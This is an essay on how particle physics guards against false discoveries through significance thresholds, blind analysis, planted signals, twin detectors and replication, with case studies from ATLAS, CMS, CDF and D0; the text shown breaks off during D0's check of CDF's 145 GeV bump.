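# Twin experiments, planted signals and outside checks in physics, and their use in checking AI safety claims

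## How a large physics experiment goes wrong, and how errors are caught

A large physics experiment is the work of a collaboration of hundreds or thousands of scientists who build and run one detector, often for decades, and publish under one name. Its size makes it hard to check. In a small science, a rival who doubts a result can rebuild the apparatus in a few months, but a second detector of the same class costs roughly as much as the first and takes about as long to build. Physicists have come to rely on three checks. They build two experiments to look for the same thing, have a few colleagues secretly plant fake signals in the data, or wait for outsiders to measure the quantity again. How well each check works depends on how experiments go wrong.

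### Recording, subtracting, and looking at what is left

A collider accelerates two beams of particles and makes them collide. A new particle created in a collision would usually fall apart at once into familiar ones, and the detector around the collision point records their tracks and energies. Electronics keep only a small fraction of the collisions, and the rest are lost. As LeCompte says in *Higgstravaganza!*, a lecture on one search for a new particle, "you cannot analyze an event that you didn't record". The analysts then apply cuts, which are selection rules such as a minimum energy, to keep the collisions that look as if they produced the particle they are looking for.

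Ordinary processes produce events that look like the signal and pass the same cuts. Physicists call these events the background. LeCompte estimated that, in a search for a particle that decays into two photons, collisions with one photon and one jet (a spray of particles that can mimic a photon) are about a thousand times as common as true photon pairs, and collisions with two jets are about a million times as common. Theory doesn't predict these rates precisely enough to subtract the background by calculation alone, so analysts estimate it from the data.

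One way to estimate the background is to pick two properties that are unrelated in background events, such as the shape of the energy deposit and the amount of stray energy around it, and sort the events into four boxes using a test on each property. Box A holds the events that pass both tests, B those that pass only the first, C those that pass only the second, and D those that fail both. If the two properties are unrelated, then A/B = C/D for the background, so the expected background in A is B × C / D. With 200 events in B, 300 in C and 600 in D, the analysts expect 100 background events in A. If A holds 130 events, someone has to decide whether the extra 30 are a discovery.

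### Sigma, and what it leaves out

Counts of random events scatter. When the expected number is 100, the actual number will typically be within about 10 of it, the square root of 100. This scatter is called statistical error, the uncertainty that comes from having limited data, and it shrinks relative to the count as data accumulate. The 30 leftover events are three times the typical scatter, so physicists call them a three-sigma excess. Sigma measures how unlikely a result would be as a chance fluctuation. Background alone would produce an excess of three sigma or more about once in 740 tries, and one of five sigma or more about once in 3.5 million. By convention, according to *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019), physicists use the words "evidence for" at three sigma and "discovery" only at five. These figures are the odds of seeing such an excess if the new particle does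 not exist, which is different from the probability that it does not exist.

Particle physicists set a strict five-sigma threshold for claiming a discovery because they look for new particles in so many places. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the rule to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. Experimenters at the time searched for new particles by looking for bumps in histograms, and Rosenfeld estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce several four-sigma bumps every year and a five-sigma bump about once in 35 years. Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley had a program called GAME that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred fakes, all drawn from a smooth curve with no particle in it. The first time it was used, the experimenter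 picked out two of the fakes as significant and dismissed all the other histograms, including his own.

The five-sigma threshold protects against chance, but not against systematic errors, which are faults in equipment, calibration or analysis that push results one way and do not shrink with more data. More data can make such an error look more convincing. Suppose the two properties in the four-box method are slightly related after all, so that the true background in box A is 105 events where the formula gives 100. The five extra events are half the typical scatter, so nobody will notice them. If the experiment runs a hundred times as long, the formula gives 10,000, the true background is 10,500 and the typical scatter is 100. The excess of 500 events is now five sigma, and the collaboration claims a discovery when there is no signal.

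Analysts know this and widen their error bars to allow for it. Roughly, they add the squares of the statistical and systematic uncertainties and take the square root. An excess of 50 events over 100, with a systematic uncertainty of 10 events, then has a significance of 50/√(100 + 100), or about 3.5 sigma instead of 5. But the systematic uncertainty is itself a guess. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, points out that if systematic errors dominate and the analysts have underestimated them by a factor of two, a five-sigma claim is really 2.5 sigma. A chance result of that size has odds of about 1 in 160, some 20,000 times higher than at five sigma.

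Physicists disagree a little about how far the five-sigma margin helps here. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) says it gives "crude protection" against such mistakes, whereas *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) says the underlying probability "is not designed to compensate for systematic errors". They can both be right, because a wide margin absorbs an error bar that is too small by a modest factor, but not a fault that nobody has listed, such as the loose fibre that made neutrinos seem faster than light in the OPERA experiment. A bad connection shifts every measurement the same way, so an eight-sigma result is no safer than a five-sigma one. Lyons would rather have a procedure that deals with uncertain systematics directly than a higher threshold for everyone. He also passes on a useful test from his colleague Bob Cousins, which is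 to work out how much larger the systematic error would have to be to bring the result down to five sigma, and then ask whether an error of that size is plausible.

### Expectation as a source of error, and blind analysis

Some errors come from the analyst. In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman show how a small bias can produce a false signal. In their example, 2,500 background events lie in the region where a particle might appear, and the analyst applies ten cuts that should each keep 90% of them. About 870 events should survive. If the analyst sets each cut while watching the result, and each setting happens to keep 1% more events than it should, the surplus compounds to roughly 10%, or 90 events. The normal scatter is about 30, so background alone now looks like a three-sigma signal. Klein and Roodman add that a 1% bias on every cut requires hard tuning,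 or a lucky fluctuation to start from, but not dishonesty.

The speed of light is the classic suspected case of experimenters who stop looking for errors once their result looks right. Four measurements between 1930 and 1940, made with different techniques, came out about 17 kilometres per second below the value that later, far more precise methods gave. In a post-mortem, the physicist R. T. Birge guessed that an investigator hunts for errors until the result comes close to the accepted value, and "Then he stops!"

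Klein and Roodman looked for the same pattern in four other quantities, including the neutron's lifetime. They compared each new measurement with the published average at the time and with the modern value. On a standard measure of misfit, where random scatter alone would give about 83, the measurements scored 131 against the earlier averages and 250 against the modern values. They were therefore closer to what physicists already believed than to the values accepted today. Klein and Roodman concede that this is only suggestive, since teams that shared a technique with a neglected flaw would also agree with each other and miss the right answer.

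Physicists guard against their own expectations with blind analysis, which means fixing the method of analysis before seeing the result. Frank Dunnington used it in 1932 to measure the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His apparatus needed an angle of about 340 degrees, and he asked his machinist to build something close to that without telling him the exact figure. He could not compute his answer until he learned the angle, which he did only after finishing everything else. The modern practice dates from around 1990 and an experiment called E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which searched for a decay of the kaon into a muon and an electron. The team hid the region of the data where the decay would appear, used the data outside it to set all the rules for selecting events, and then looked inside the region and found no events. Other groups hide the answer instead. The KTeV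 collaboration had a program add a secret number to the quantity it was measuring, and removed the number one week before making the result public.

MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a Nobel laureate in physics, urged the rest of science to adopt blinding. They argued that it filters out bias and also makes investigators consider the opposite of what they expect. They also wanted researchers to test how well the various methods of blinding work, acknowledging that much of the case for it rests on examples like measurements of the speed of light.

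Blinding has drawbacks. Burton Richter told Klein and Roodman about a search for a rare pion decay in which his group concentrated so hard on reducing background that it missed a signal which "could have been seen on the first day". Blinding also guards only against bias from the analyst's expectations, so an error such as a miscalibrated clock will affect a blind analysis as much as an open one.

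### A twin, a planted signal, an outside measurement

Twin experiments are two experiments built to look for the same thing with different equipment and separate teams. ATLAS and CMS both searched for the Higgs boson, and before that CDF and D0 both searched for the top quark at the Tevatron collider near Chicago. According to *Signal Significance in Particle Physics*, CDF's excess had a one-in-a-million chance of arising from background, and D0's a two-in-a-million chance. If the two were independent, the chance of both arising from background was two in a trillion. A twin is good at exposing a fault in one detector or one team's work, whether in the hardware, the calibration or the choice of cuts, but it cannot expose a fault in anything the two experiments share, such as the accelerator that CDF and D0 both used.

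Having a second team analyze the same data is cheaper than running a second experiment, but it is a weaker check. Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) gave 29 research groups the same data set and asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty groups found a statistically significant link and nine did not, and the estimates ranged from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a strong effect. The differences showed how much the result depended on choices in the analysis, but an error in the data would have affected all 29 groups.

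A planted signal, or blind injection, is a fake signal that a few people secretly put into an experiment to test whether the analysts find it and judge it correctly. LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, did this with the event its members called the Big Dog. A plant can show that a search overlooks real events, or that a collaboration has no agreed standard for claiming one. It also changes how people behave, because anyone who sees a convincing signal has a reason to distrust it. It cannot reveal a false signal caused by a real fault, because the only false signal it tests is the planted one. One plant is also too few to give a good estimate of the miss rate, the share of real or planted cases that a test fails to find. A search that misses half of all signals will still find a single plant half the time, and a team would need 59 finds in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that its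 search misses fewer than one in twenty.

Replication is a new measurement of the same quantity, by the same group or by another. When the same group collects more data with the same apparatus, only the statistical error shrinks. An outside group using a different method can catch nearly everything, including faults that a pair of twin experiments share, unless its own method shares them too. In the 1960s, many supposed new particles disappeared when experiments were repeated, and Rosenfeld advised experimenters to treat a bump below five sigma as a call to repeat the experiment. Replication is slow, and it can fail if the new team knows the old answer and steers towards it. The team at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada guarded against this when it added salt to its detector and measured the flux of neutrinos from the Sun again. It mixed an unknown number of extra neutron events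 into the data and removed an unknown fraction of all events, so that the analysts could not aim at their earlier figure. The first measurement was 5.09 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second and the second was 4.90 million, a difference well within the errors.

### What a shared fault does to a second experiment

Suppose that no new particle exists, and that each of two experiments has a 5% chance of a fault of its own that makes it claim one. If the faults are independent, the probability that both experiments are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Requiring both experiments to find the particle therefore cuts the risk of a false discovery twentyfold.

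A shared fault is an error that affects two supposedly independent checks because they rely on the same component, data or assumption. If a shared fault has a 1% chance of occurring, and each experiment otherwise has a 5% chance of being wrong, a single experiment is wrong with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%. Both are wrong with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025, or about 1.25%, so the second experiment cuts the chance of error about fivefold.

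| Experiments that all make the same false claim | No shared fault | 1% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5.95% |
| Two | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| Three | 0.0125% | 1.01% |

The 5% and the 1% are illustrative, and nobody has measured such rates for real detectors. The calculation assumes that private faults occur independently of each other and of the shared fault, that the shared fault always affects every experiment, and that chance fluctuations are rare enough to ignore. It also assumes that two private faults produce the same false claim, which makes twin experiments look less reliable than they are, because unrelated faults would seldom put a bump at the same mass. If only one pair in ten matched, the probability that both experiments make the same false claim would fall from 0.25% to 0.025% without a shared fault, but only from 1.25% to 1.02% with one, because the 1% chance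 of a shared fault would remain.

A LIGO search in 2003 produced a false signal, which Weinstein (2017) describes in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*. The search used three detectors, two in the same vacuum enclosure at Hanford in Washington State and one in Louisiana. The collaboration had fixed its procedure without seeing the results, and when it looked, it found one event, present in all three detectors. The event came from a propeller plane whose pilot had got lost and flown over Hanford. The plane's noise reached both Hanford detectors at once, while the Louisiana detector happened to have a small upward fluctuation at the same moment. Microphones on the site had picked up the plane, but the analysts had no rule for discarding such events because private aircraft are not allowed to fly over Hanford.

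The three detectors were effectively two independent ones. In the illustrative figures, adding a third experiment with the same weakness lowers the risk only from 1.25% to 1.01%. Halving the chance of the shared fault lowers it to 0.75% without a third experiment.

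## ATLAS and CMS: two detectors for one particle

ATLAS and CMS are the best-known twin experiments in physics. They stand on opposite sides of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where two beams of protons collide. Both are general-purpose detectors, which record almost everything that comes out of a collision. Their first task was to find the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists predicted in the 1960s as part of an explanation of how elementary particles get mass.

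### Four proposals for two places

CERN planned to put the LHC in the tunnel of an older machine, the Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP). The beams could cross at eight points. LEP's experiments occupied four, and two of the others had good rock for digging new caverns. Europhysics News (1992) reported that CERN had set those two aside for large general-purpose detectors. CERN's 1991 design study had already proposed two such experiments. Physicists at LEP had known in advance what they would measure, but the LHC was built to explore unknown territory, where an independent check is worth more because nobody knows what a correct result should look like.

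In March 1992 four groups presented detector designs at Evian-les-Bains. Europhysics News (1992) described them side by side, and the main difference was the magnet. A magnetic field bends the path of a charged particle, and the higher the particle's momentum, the less its path bends. ASCOT and EAGLE wanted toroids, which are ring-shaped magnets, in the outer part of the detector to measure muons. Muons are heavy relatives of the electron that pass through material that stops almost everything else. CMS and L3+1 wanted a solenoid, a single long coil around the beam. L3+1 would have reused the magnet of an existing LEP detector, raising it about a metre to the height of the new beam.

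CERN expected each pair to merge. ASCOT and EAGLE did, becoming ATLAS, but CMS and L3+1 submitted separate proposals, so three teams were competing for two places. According to CERN Courier's *Towards a Higgs boson* (2013), everyone understood, though nobody spelled out, that there was only enough money for two general-purpose experiments. The LHC Committee, a scientific panel that reviewed the proposals, put the teams through "seven rounds of intense encounters" before provisionally recommending ATLAS and CMS in June 1993. The committee may not have been looking for contrasting detectors, but it chose one toroid design and one solenoid design.

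The ATLAS and CMS collaborations submitted full technical proposals in December 1994, and CERN's director-general approved construction in July 1997. By then CERN had chosen the two sites, which Europhysics News (1996) described as new underground areas opposite each other on the ring.

### What the second detector cost, and who paid

CERN set a ceiling of 475 million Swiss francs on the materials for each detector, and both went over it. The ATLAS Collaboration's *2007* (2008), a closing account for that year, lists 447.6 million francs of construction spending, not counting the cost of completing the detector. According to the ATLAS Collaboration's *ATLAS Progress Report for the November 2008 RRB* (2008), completion needed another 72.6 million, bringing the total to about 520 million. For CMS, the CMS Collaboration's *Summary of Expenditure for CMS Construction* (2009) gives 529 million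 francs up to the end of 2008. The magnet cost 125 million of that and the calorimeter for photons and electrons another 117 million.

| Contributions to construction, million Swiss francs | ATLAS (to 2007, without completion) | CMS (to 2008) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 76 | 120 |
| CERN | 55 | 106 |
| Switzerland | 16 | 87 |
| Italy | 45 | 68 |
| France | 53 | 31 |
| All contributors | 448 | 529 |

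ATLAS and CMS are separate collaborations, funded mostly by national agencies. CERN is a member of each and paid about 14% of the cost of materials for ATLAS and 20% for CMS, according to Cid Vidal's *LHC Cost*. The US counts its own spending differently, and Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory near Chicago, puts it at $164 million for ATLAS and $167 million for CMS.

Partners could pay in cash or in kind. Pakistan, for example, made the steel feet that support the CMS magnet, and the collaboration credited it with 625,000 francs. The agreement was "not legally binding, but honor bound", in the words of a presentation on CMS by CERN (2004), and a Resources Review Board oversaw spending. The arrangement worked, with some strain. ATLAS expected a deficit of 6 million francs at the end of 2008, mainly because some agencies paid late, and it started up with about 35% of the computing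 power it eventually wanted for selecting events.

CERN Bulletin's *Cost comparisons* puts the collider at 4.6 billion francs, and the materials for one detector at about a year's budget of a large Formula 1 team. At half a billion francs, the second detector added roughly a ninth to the price of the collider. CERN could afford two detectors because they share the most expensive component, the collider.

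### How the designs differ, part by part

Physicists give the masses of particles in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), and a proton weighs a little under 1 GeV. Luciano Maiani, a former director-general of CERN, recalled in *The LHC Timeline* (2017) that the detectors had to be able to find a Higgs boson as heavy as 800 GeV. If it were light, between about 114 and 150 GeV, the best chances of finding it were in its decays into two photons and into two Z bosons, which can each decay into a pair of electrons or muons. At 125 GeV, by LeCompte's figures, only about one Higgs boson in 500 decays into two photons, and about one in 7,000 gives four usable electrons or muons. But the detector can measure all the products of these decays, so the events cluster around one mass. The true width of the cluster is less than 0.01 GeV, so the observed width depends entirely on the instrument.

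The largest difference is in the electromagnetic calorimeters, which absorb photons and electrons and measure their energy. ATLAS uses layers of lead in liquid argon, folded like an accordion, as Bosman (2008), in *ATLAS Detector Status and Physics Startup Plans*, describes. CMS uses about 76,000 crystals of lead tungstate, which give off light when a particle hits them. The design precision of the two, as LeCompte gives it, is

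- ATLAS: error/E = 10%/√E ⊕ 0.7% ⊕ 0.2/E
- CMS: error/E = 2.7%/√E ⊕ 0.55% ⊕ 0.16/E

where E is the energy in GeV and ⊕ means adding the squares and taking the square root. For a 60 GeV photon, which is typical of a light Higgs boson, ATLAS should be off by about 1.5%, or 0.9 GeV, and CMS by about 0.7%, or 0.4 GeV. A narrower bump sits on top of less background.

ATLAS instead has a calorimeter with many fine segments, so analysts can see how a shower of particles develops, tell a real photon from a jet that resembles one, and estimate the photon's direction. Calculating the mass of a photon pair requires the angle between the photons, and therefore the point in the beam pipe where they started. That point is hard to find because photons leave no tracks and many protons collide at nearly the same moment. According to *The Higgs Boson Discovery* (Paus and Rosati, 2024), ATLAS found it partly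 by tracing the photons back through the segments, whereas CMS inferred it from the tracks of the other particles in the event. A mistake in one of these methods would blur or shift the bump in one experiment only.

The magnets and muon systems differ as much. ATLAS has a 2-tesla solenoid around its inner tracker and eight large air-core toroids in the central part of its muon system, so it can measure a muon's momentum in the outer chambers without relying on the tracker. CMS has one 4-tesla solenoid that contains both the tracker and the calorimeters, and its muon chambers sit in the 12,500 tonnes of steel outside the coil. A misaligned chamber or a badly mapped field in one detector would not be repeated in the other. ATLAS's main calorimeter for hadrons (protons, pions and other particles made of quarks) is iron with plastic tiles that glow when particles pass through them, while Smith,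 in *Physics and Detectors at the LHC and the SLHC*, lists brass and plastic for CMS.

Some failures in large detectors are specific to one detector's design. In May 2008, three of the six compressors in ATLAS's evaporative cooling plant failed and contaminated the coolant, and the repair took until late July. CMS had no such plant. Late deliveries of power supplies also delayed ATLAS's muon system that year, but the single company that made them was supplying the other LHC experiments too.

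### What they share

Dan Green, a physicist on CMS, told Popular Science's *Hello, Higgs Boson* that the detectors use different methods and so have different errors, which makes it much less likely that a signal in both is a fluke. That is true of the hardware, but in the rest of the chain the two experiments have a good deal in common:

- **The beam.** The same protons, at the same energy, circulate through both. If CERN had the energy wrong, both teams would compare their data with the wrong predictions.
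- **Simulation programs.** Both teams tune their selection rules on simulated collisions, and both simulate the passage of particles through matter with the same software, Geant4.
- **Theoretical predictions.** Both compare their counts with the same calculated production rate for the Higgs boson, which had an estimated uncertainty of about 15% in 2012.
- **Statistical conventions.** A joint group, the LHC Higgs Combination Group, wrote the procedure by which both teams turn event counts into sigmas.
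- **The literature.** Both read the same papers, and both knew from earlier measurements that the Higgs boson was probably light.

Both collaborations also set their energy scales by requiring that electron pairs from Z bosons come out at the Z boson's known mass, and then assume that photons behave almost like electrons. LeCompte, who had coordinated physics analysis on ATLAS, pointed out that both experiments designed their searches for the Higgs boson of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, rather than for any particle that decays into two photons. ATLAS sorted its photon events into ten categories based on that theory's predictions, which added a little less than one sigma to the result. If the particle had been a different one, this design choice would have made both searches weaker than they could have been.

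A shared fault matters more in some channels than in others. In the two-photon search, each team fitted a smooth curve to its own data and looked for a bump above it, so an error in theory or simulation could not easily create one. In the search for four leptons (electrons or muons), both teams simulated the main background and scaled it to the theoretical rate. An error in that rate would have changed the estimated excess in both experiments, though it would not have made the extra events cluster at one mass.

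### The Higgs search, December 2011 to July 2012

On 13 December 2011 both collaborations presented their results from a year of collisions at 7 TeV. They had narrowed the Higgs boson's possible mass to between about 115 and 130 GeV, and both saw a small excess of events near 125 GeV, but neither claimed a discovery. The excess was 3.6 sigma at 125 to 126 GeV in ATLAS and 2.6 sigma at around 124 GeV in CMS. These were local significances, which measure how unlikely a fluctuation that large would be at one particular mass and don't allow for the many other masses at which it could have appeared.

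Collisions resumed in spring 2012 at 8 TeV, and both teams analyzed the new data blind. They tuned their cuts on simulated events, checked the simulation against real data from regions where no signal could be, and opened the signal region only after the working groups had agreed on the procedure and frozen it. But each team still knew from December the masses at which it and the other team had seen an excess in the 2011 data.

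Gianotti and Incandela (2022, in *Higgs10*), who led ATLAS and CMS at the time, described the following weeks ten years later. By mid-June, ATLAS had seen an excess in the two-photon channel in new data, at the same mass as before, but nothing in the rarer four-lepton channel. CMS then unblinded its analysis and found an excess of four sigma in the two-photon channel and three sigma in the four-lepton channel. Around the same time, the first four-lepton candidates appeared in the ATLAS data. The two leaders had agreed not to go to Rolf Heuer, CERN's director-general, until they had a signal in both channels, so they went to him then.

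Paus and Rosati write that both experiments kept their signal regions hidden until the procedures were final, and that both teams kept working on their analyses until the last few weeks. This is hard to reconcile with an ATLAS excess that people were already watching by mid-June. ATLAS may have approved its photon analysis early and then followed the excess as data came in, but none of the four physicists says so.

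Gianotti and Incandela told each other their results almost daily but did not pass the other team's results on to their own collaborations. Apart from them, only Heuer knew both. They wanted to prevent leaks and keep the two teams from influencing each other. Paul Padley, who worked on CMS, told Popular Science that when he had lunch with friends from ATLAS, they talked about the accelerator, dark matter or the world economy instead of the Higgs search. This separation was stricter than blind analysis alone, which keeps a team from adjusting its analysis to get the answer it prefers. Once a team has unblinded its data, it could still choose its last checks in a way that moves its result towards another team's.

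In the week of 18 June, CERN's governing council decided that the collaborations should make any announcement at CERN rather than at the summer conference in Melbourne. CERN set the seminar for 4 July, and the teams were still checking results a few days before. Strassler, a theoretical physicist, recorded the figures for each channel on his blog during the talks. Both collaborations submitted papers with some additional analysis at the end of July.

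| | ATLAS, 4 July | ATLAS, published | CMS, 4 July | CMS, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photons | 4.5 sigma | 4.5 sigma | 4.1 sigma | 4.1 sigma |
| Four leptons | 3.4 sigma | 3.6 sigma | 3 sigma | 3.2 sigma |
| Two W bosons | no 2012 data shown | 2.8 sigma | small excess | 1.6 sigma |
| All channels together | 5.0 sigma | 5.9 sigma | 4.9 sigma | 5.0 sigma |
| Mass (GeV) | about 126.5 | 126.0 ± 0.6 | 125.3 ± 0.6 | 125.3 ± 0.6 |

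The published ATLAS figure rose mainly because the paper included 2012 data on decays into two W bosons. Symmetry's *Physicists show strengthened signals of Higgs-like particle in publications* gives 5.9 sigma for it, and Paus and Rosati give 6.0. The CMS figure of 4.9 sigma on 4 July covered all five channels. Photons and leptons alone had given 5.0, but the total was slightly lower because CMS saw no excess in decays into tau leptons.

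Paus and Rosati report that, if the particle was the Standard Model Higgs boson, the expected significance was about 4.9 sigma for ATLAS and 5.8 for CMS. ATLAS did better than expected and CMS did worse. Separate samples of a real signal should scatter like this, and the pattern would be odd if a common error had pushed both results up. Strassler thought the evidence was convincing whether it was divided into ATLAS and CMS, photons and leptons, or 2011 and 2012. He also told a sceptical reader that "if we had only one, I would be much more cautious". At the Tevatron, CDF and D0 had about 3 sigma in the same mass region, from decays into bottom quarks.

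In 2012, ATLAS and CMS confirmed each other's result. Neither caught an error in the other, because neither had made one that mattered. This shows that the two can agree on a real signal, but we need a different case to learn how they behave when one or both see a false one.

### The bump at 750 GeV

That case came three years later, on 15 December 2015, when the collaborations presented their first results from collisions at 13 TeV. Both had more photon pairs than expected at a mass of about 750 GeV, six times that of the Higgs boson. The excess in ATLAS had a local significance of 3.6 sigma at 750 GeV, or 3.9 if the particle was assumed to be broad, and the excess in CMS had 2.6 sigma at about 760 GeV. The two experiments had reported the same local significances, 3.6 and 2.6, for the Higgs boson in December 2011.

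The figures were much weaker after correcting for all the other masses at which a bump could have appeared, at about 2 sigma for ATLAS and 1.2 for CMS. This correction is somewhat too strict when two experiments are considered together, though. Once ATLAS has a bump at 750 GeV, only that mass matters for CMS, and chance produces 2.6 sigma at a given mass about once in 200 tries. Many theorists took the coincidence seriously, and by the following summer they had written more than 500 papers about what the new particle might be.

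In August 2016, at a conference in Chicago, both collaborations showed results from new data, each with about four times as much as it had collected in 2015. Neither found a significant excess near 750 GeV. The earlier excesses had been chance fluctuations at nearly the same mass. Together the collaborations run hundreds of searches, each covering a wide range of masses, so a one-in-200 coincidence is bound to happen occasionally.

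This was a statistical error, and more data corrected it. The second detector didn't help much at first and probably made things worse, because two weak bumps at the same mass looked far more persuasive than one. The five-sigma rule protected the collaborations from a false claim, since neither had come near that threshold. In hindsight, the Higgs hints of 2011 had better support than the bump of 2015, for reasons that sigma doesn't measure. The hints appeared in a narrow range of masses that earlier searches had left open, and theory required the particle, whereas nobody had predicted one at 750 GeV.

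### An excess at the threshold for top-quark pairs

The most recent test of ATLAS and CMS as a pair involves the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. Its mass is about 172.5 GeV, so a collision must supply at least 345 GeV to make a top quark and its antiparticle. Just above that energy, the two move slowly and can attract each other before they decay. Theorists had predicted that they might briefly form something close to a bound state, which they call toponium.

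CMS reported in March 2025 that it had more top pairs near the threshold than the standard calculation predicts, with a significance above five sigma. It had been looking for heavier relatives of the Higgs boson in collisions recorded from 2016 to 2018. In July ATLAS reported the same excess at 7.7 sigma, where it had expected 5.7. Physicists give production rates in picobarns, and the two measurements were

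- CMS: 8.8 picobarns, with an uncertainty of +1.2 and −1.4
- ATLAS: 9.0 ± 1.3 picobarns

This is about 1% of all top pairs. A simplified calculation for toponium gives roughly 6.4 picobarns, which is low but not badly so.

A fault in one detector is now a very unlikely explanation for the excess, since ATLAS and CMS both see one of the same size with very different equipment. But a second experiment can't easily rule out an error in the prediction that both teams compare their data with. The Higgs boson appeared as a narrow bump on a smooth background that the teams could measure in their own data. Top pairs in these analyses decay partly into neutrinos, which escape the detector, so the analysts have to reconstruct the mass indirectly, and the excess appears as a smeared-out surplus over a predicted shape. Both teams get that shape from the same kind of calculation and simulation, so if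 it is wrong near the threshold, both will measure an excess and their results will agree.

The near-identical figures add little reassurance on this point, because they share some theoretical uncertainty and ATLAS, unlike in June 2012, knew the CMS figure when it published its own. As of 2025, both collaborations considered the excess real and well described by toponium, but they had not ruled out a new particle with similar properties. Better calculations of top-pair production near the threshold would do more to settle the question than a third detector of the same kind.

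### Combining the two

Once both experiments have a result, physicists can combine the data to get a more precise one. ATLAS and CMS did this as early as November 2011, when they jointly excluded a Standard Model Higgs boson with a mass between 141 and 476 GeV. To combine the data, analysts from both experiments fit the two data sets together. They treat uncertainties specific to one experiment, such as its calorimeter calibration, as independent, and shared ones, such as the theoretical production rate, as a single unknown that shifts both results.

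The second step matters because shared errors don't average out. If each experiment has a private error *a* and a shared error *s*, their average has an error of √(*a*²/2 + *s*²). With both errors at 0.3, one experiment has an uncertainty of 0.42 and two together have 0.37. If the analysts forgot that *s* was common to both, they would claim 0.30, and the true error could not fall below that however many experiments were added.

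In 2015, ATLAS and CMS combined their measurements of the Higgs boson's mass. ATLAS had measured 126.0 GeV from photons and 124.5 GeV from leptons, while CMS had measured 124.7 GeV from photons and 125.6 GeV from leptons. With only the ATLAS results, physicists might reasonably have wondered whether there were two particles, or whether one of the detector's energy scales was wrong. Because the CMS values differed in the opposite direction, chance became the likelier explanation. The combined value was 125.09 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.24 GeV, most of it statistical.

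ATLAS and CMS combined 15 measurements of the top quark's mass from the LHC's first run and got 172.52 ± 0.33 GeV. The systematic uncertainty, 0.30 GeV, is about twice the statistical uncertainty.

Pooling data can also strengthen a weak signal. In 2023 the collaborations combined their searches for Higgs bosons that decay into a Z boson and a photon. The signal had a significance of 2.2 sigma in ATLAS and 2.6 in CMS, and 3.4 in the combined data, enough to count as evidence. But there is no second LHC result to check a pooled result against, so the collaborations first publish their own measurements, and the joint group tests whether these are compatible before combining them.

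## CDF: two results that other detectors disputed

ATLAS and CMS have so far agreed on their main results, including the false one at 750 GeV. At the Tevatron, physicists twice had to decide what to do when one detector found something that others did not. The Tevatron, at Fermilab near Chicago, collided protons with antiprotons at 1.96 TeV and closed in September 2011. Its two detectors were CDF (the Collider Detector at Fermilab) and D0 (also written DZero). Riesselmann and Yurkewicz, in *DZero weighs in on unexpected CDF result*, reported that the two detector teams had published more than 500 measurements in ten years and agreed more than 99% of the time. Most of those measurements probably matched theory, so the agreement rate is a poor guide to how often a surprise from one detector was real.

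### A bump near 145 GeV

The first conflict began with events that contained two jets and a W boson, one of the particles that carry the weak nuclear force. CDF recognized the W boson by an electron or muon and missing energy, which a neutrino had carried away. From the energies and directions of the two jets, the analysts could work out the mass of a particle that might have decayed into them. The collaboration had already used this method to measure pairs of W and Z bosons, which make a peak below 100 GeV. It then raised the minimum jet energy from 20 to 30 GeV to look at higher masses.

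In April 2011, *Invariant Mass Distribution of Jet Pairs* (Aaltonen, Álvarez González et al., 2011) reported an excess of jet pairs with masses between 120 and 160 GeV. The excess was 156 ± 42 events with electrons and 97 ± 38 with muons, centred on 144 GeV, and the bump was as wide as a narrow particle would appear in CDF's detector. The significance was 3.2 sigma after the team allowed for bumps at other masses between 120 and 200 GeV and for the worst combination of the systematic errors it had listed. If the excess was a new particle, the Tevatron was producing it at a rate of about 4 picobarns, more than 300 times the rate expected for a Higgs boson of similar mass, so it could not be the ordinary Higgs.

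Most of the events came from a W boson produced along with two unrelated jets, and their number falls steeply as the mass rises. In the two-photon Higgs search, ATLAS and CMS later found the shape of this kind of background by fitting their own data. CDF took the shape from simulation, and the team wrote that the analysis "critically depends" on it. In the team's many checks, the excess survived shifts of 5 GeV in each selection threshold, and a more refined theoretical calculation of the background raised its significance slightly, to 3.4 sigma. But with the old 20 GeV minimum for jets, which let in four times as much background, the significance fell to about one sigma. The simulation did not quite reproduce the angle between the two jets, and attempts to correct for this moved the significance up or down by one sigma.

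By the start of June, CDF had analysed 7.3 inverse femtobarns of data (a measure of the number of collisions), up from 4.3, and the significance had risen to about 4.1 sigma. Carroll (2011), in *D0 Decides to be Debbie Downers*, remarked that the bump had become more prominent instead of fading. Theorists had written at least a dozen papers to explain it. Significance grows roughly as the square root of the amount of data, so the signal of a real particle at 3.2 sigma should have reached about 4.2. A systematic error would have grown in the same way, so the extra data ruled out little except a chance fluctuation.

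### D0 repeats the analysis

D0 responded on 10 June with *Bounds on an anomalous dijet resonance in W+jets production in ppbar collisions* (Abazov, Abbott and colleagues, 2011), which analysed the same amount of data as CDF's first paper and closely followed its selection rules. D0 normally corrects its simulation for known flaws in jet angles. It left those corrections out to match CDF's analysis more closely, and showed separately that including them did not change the conclusion.

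The DZero team found no bump. Their best fit for a particle at 145 GeV was 0.8 picobarns, with an uncertainty of about the same size, and they rejected a rate of 4 picobarns at 4.3 sigma. To check that their analysis could detect such a particle, they added a fake 4-picobarn signal to their own data and repeated the statistical analysis. The signal stood out clearly. Everyone involved knew about the fake signal, so this tested the method but not the judgement of the people using it.

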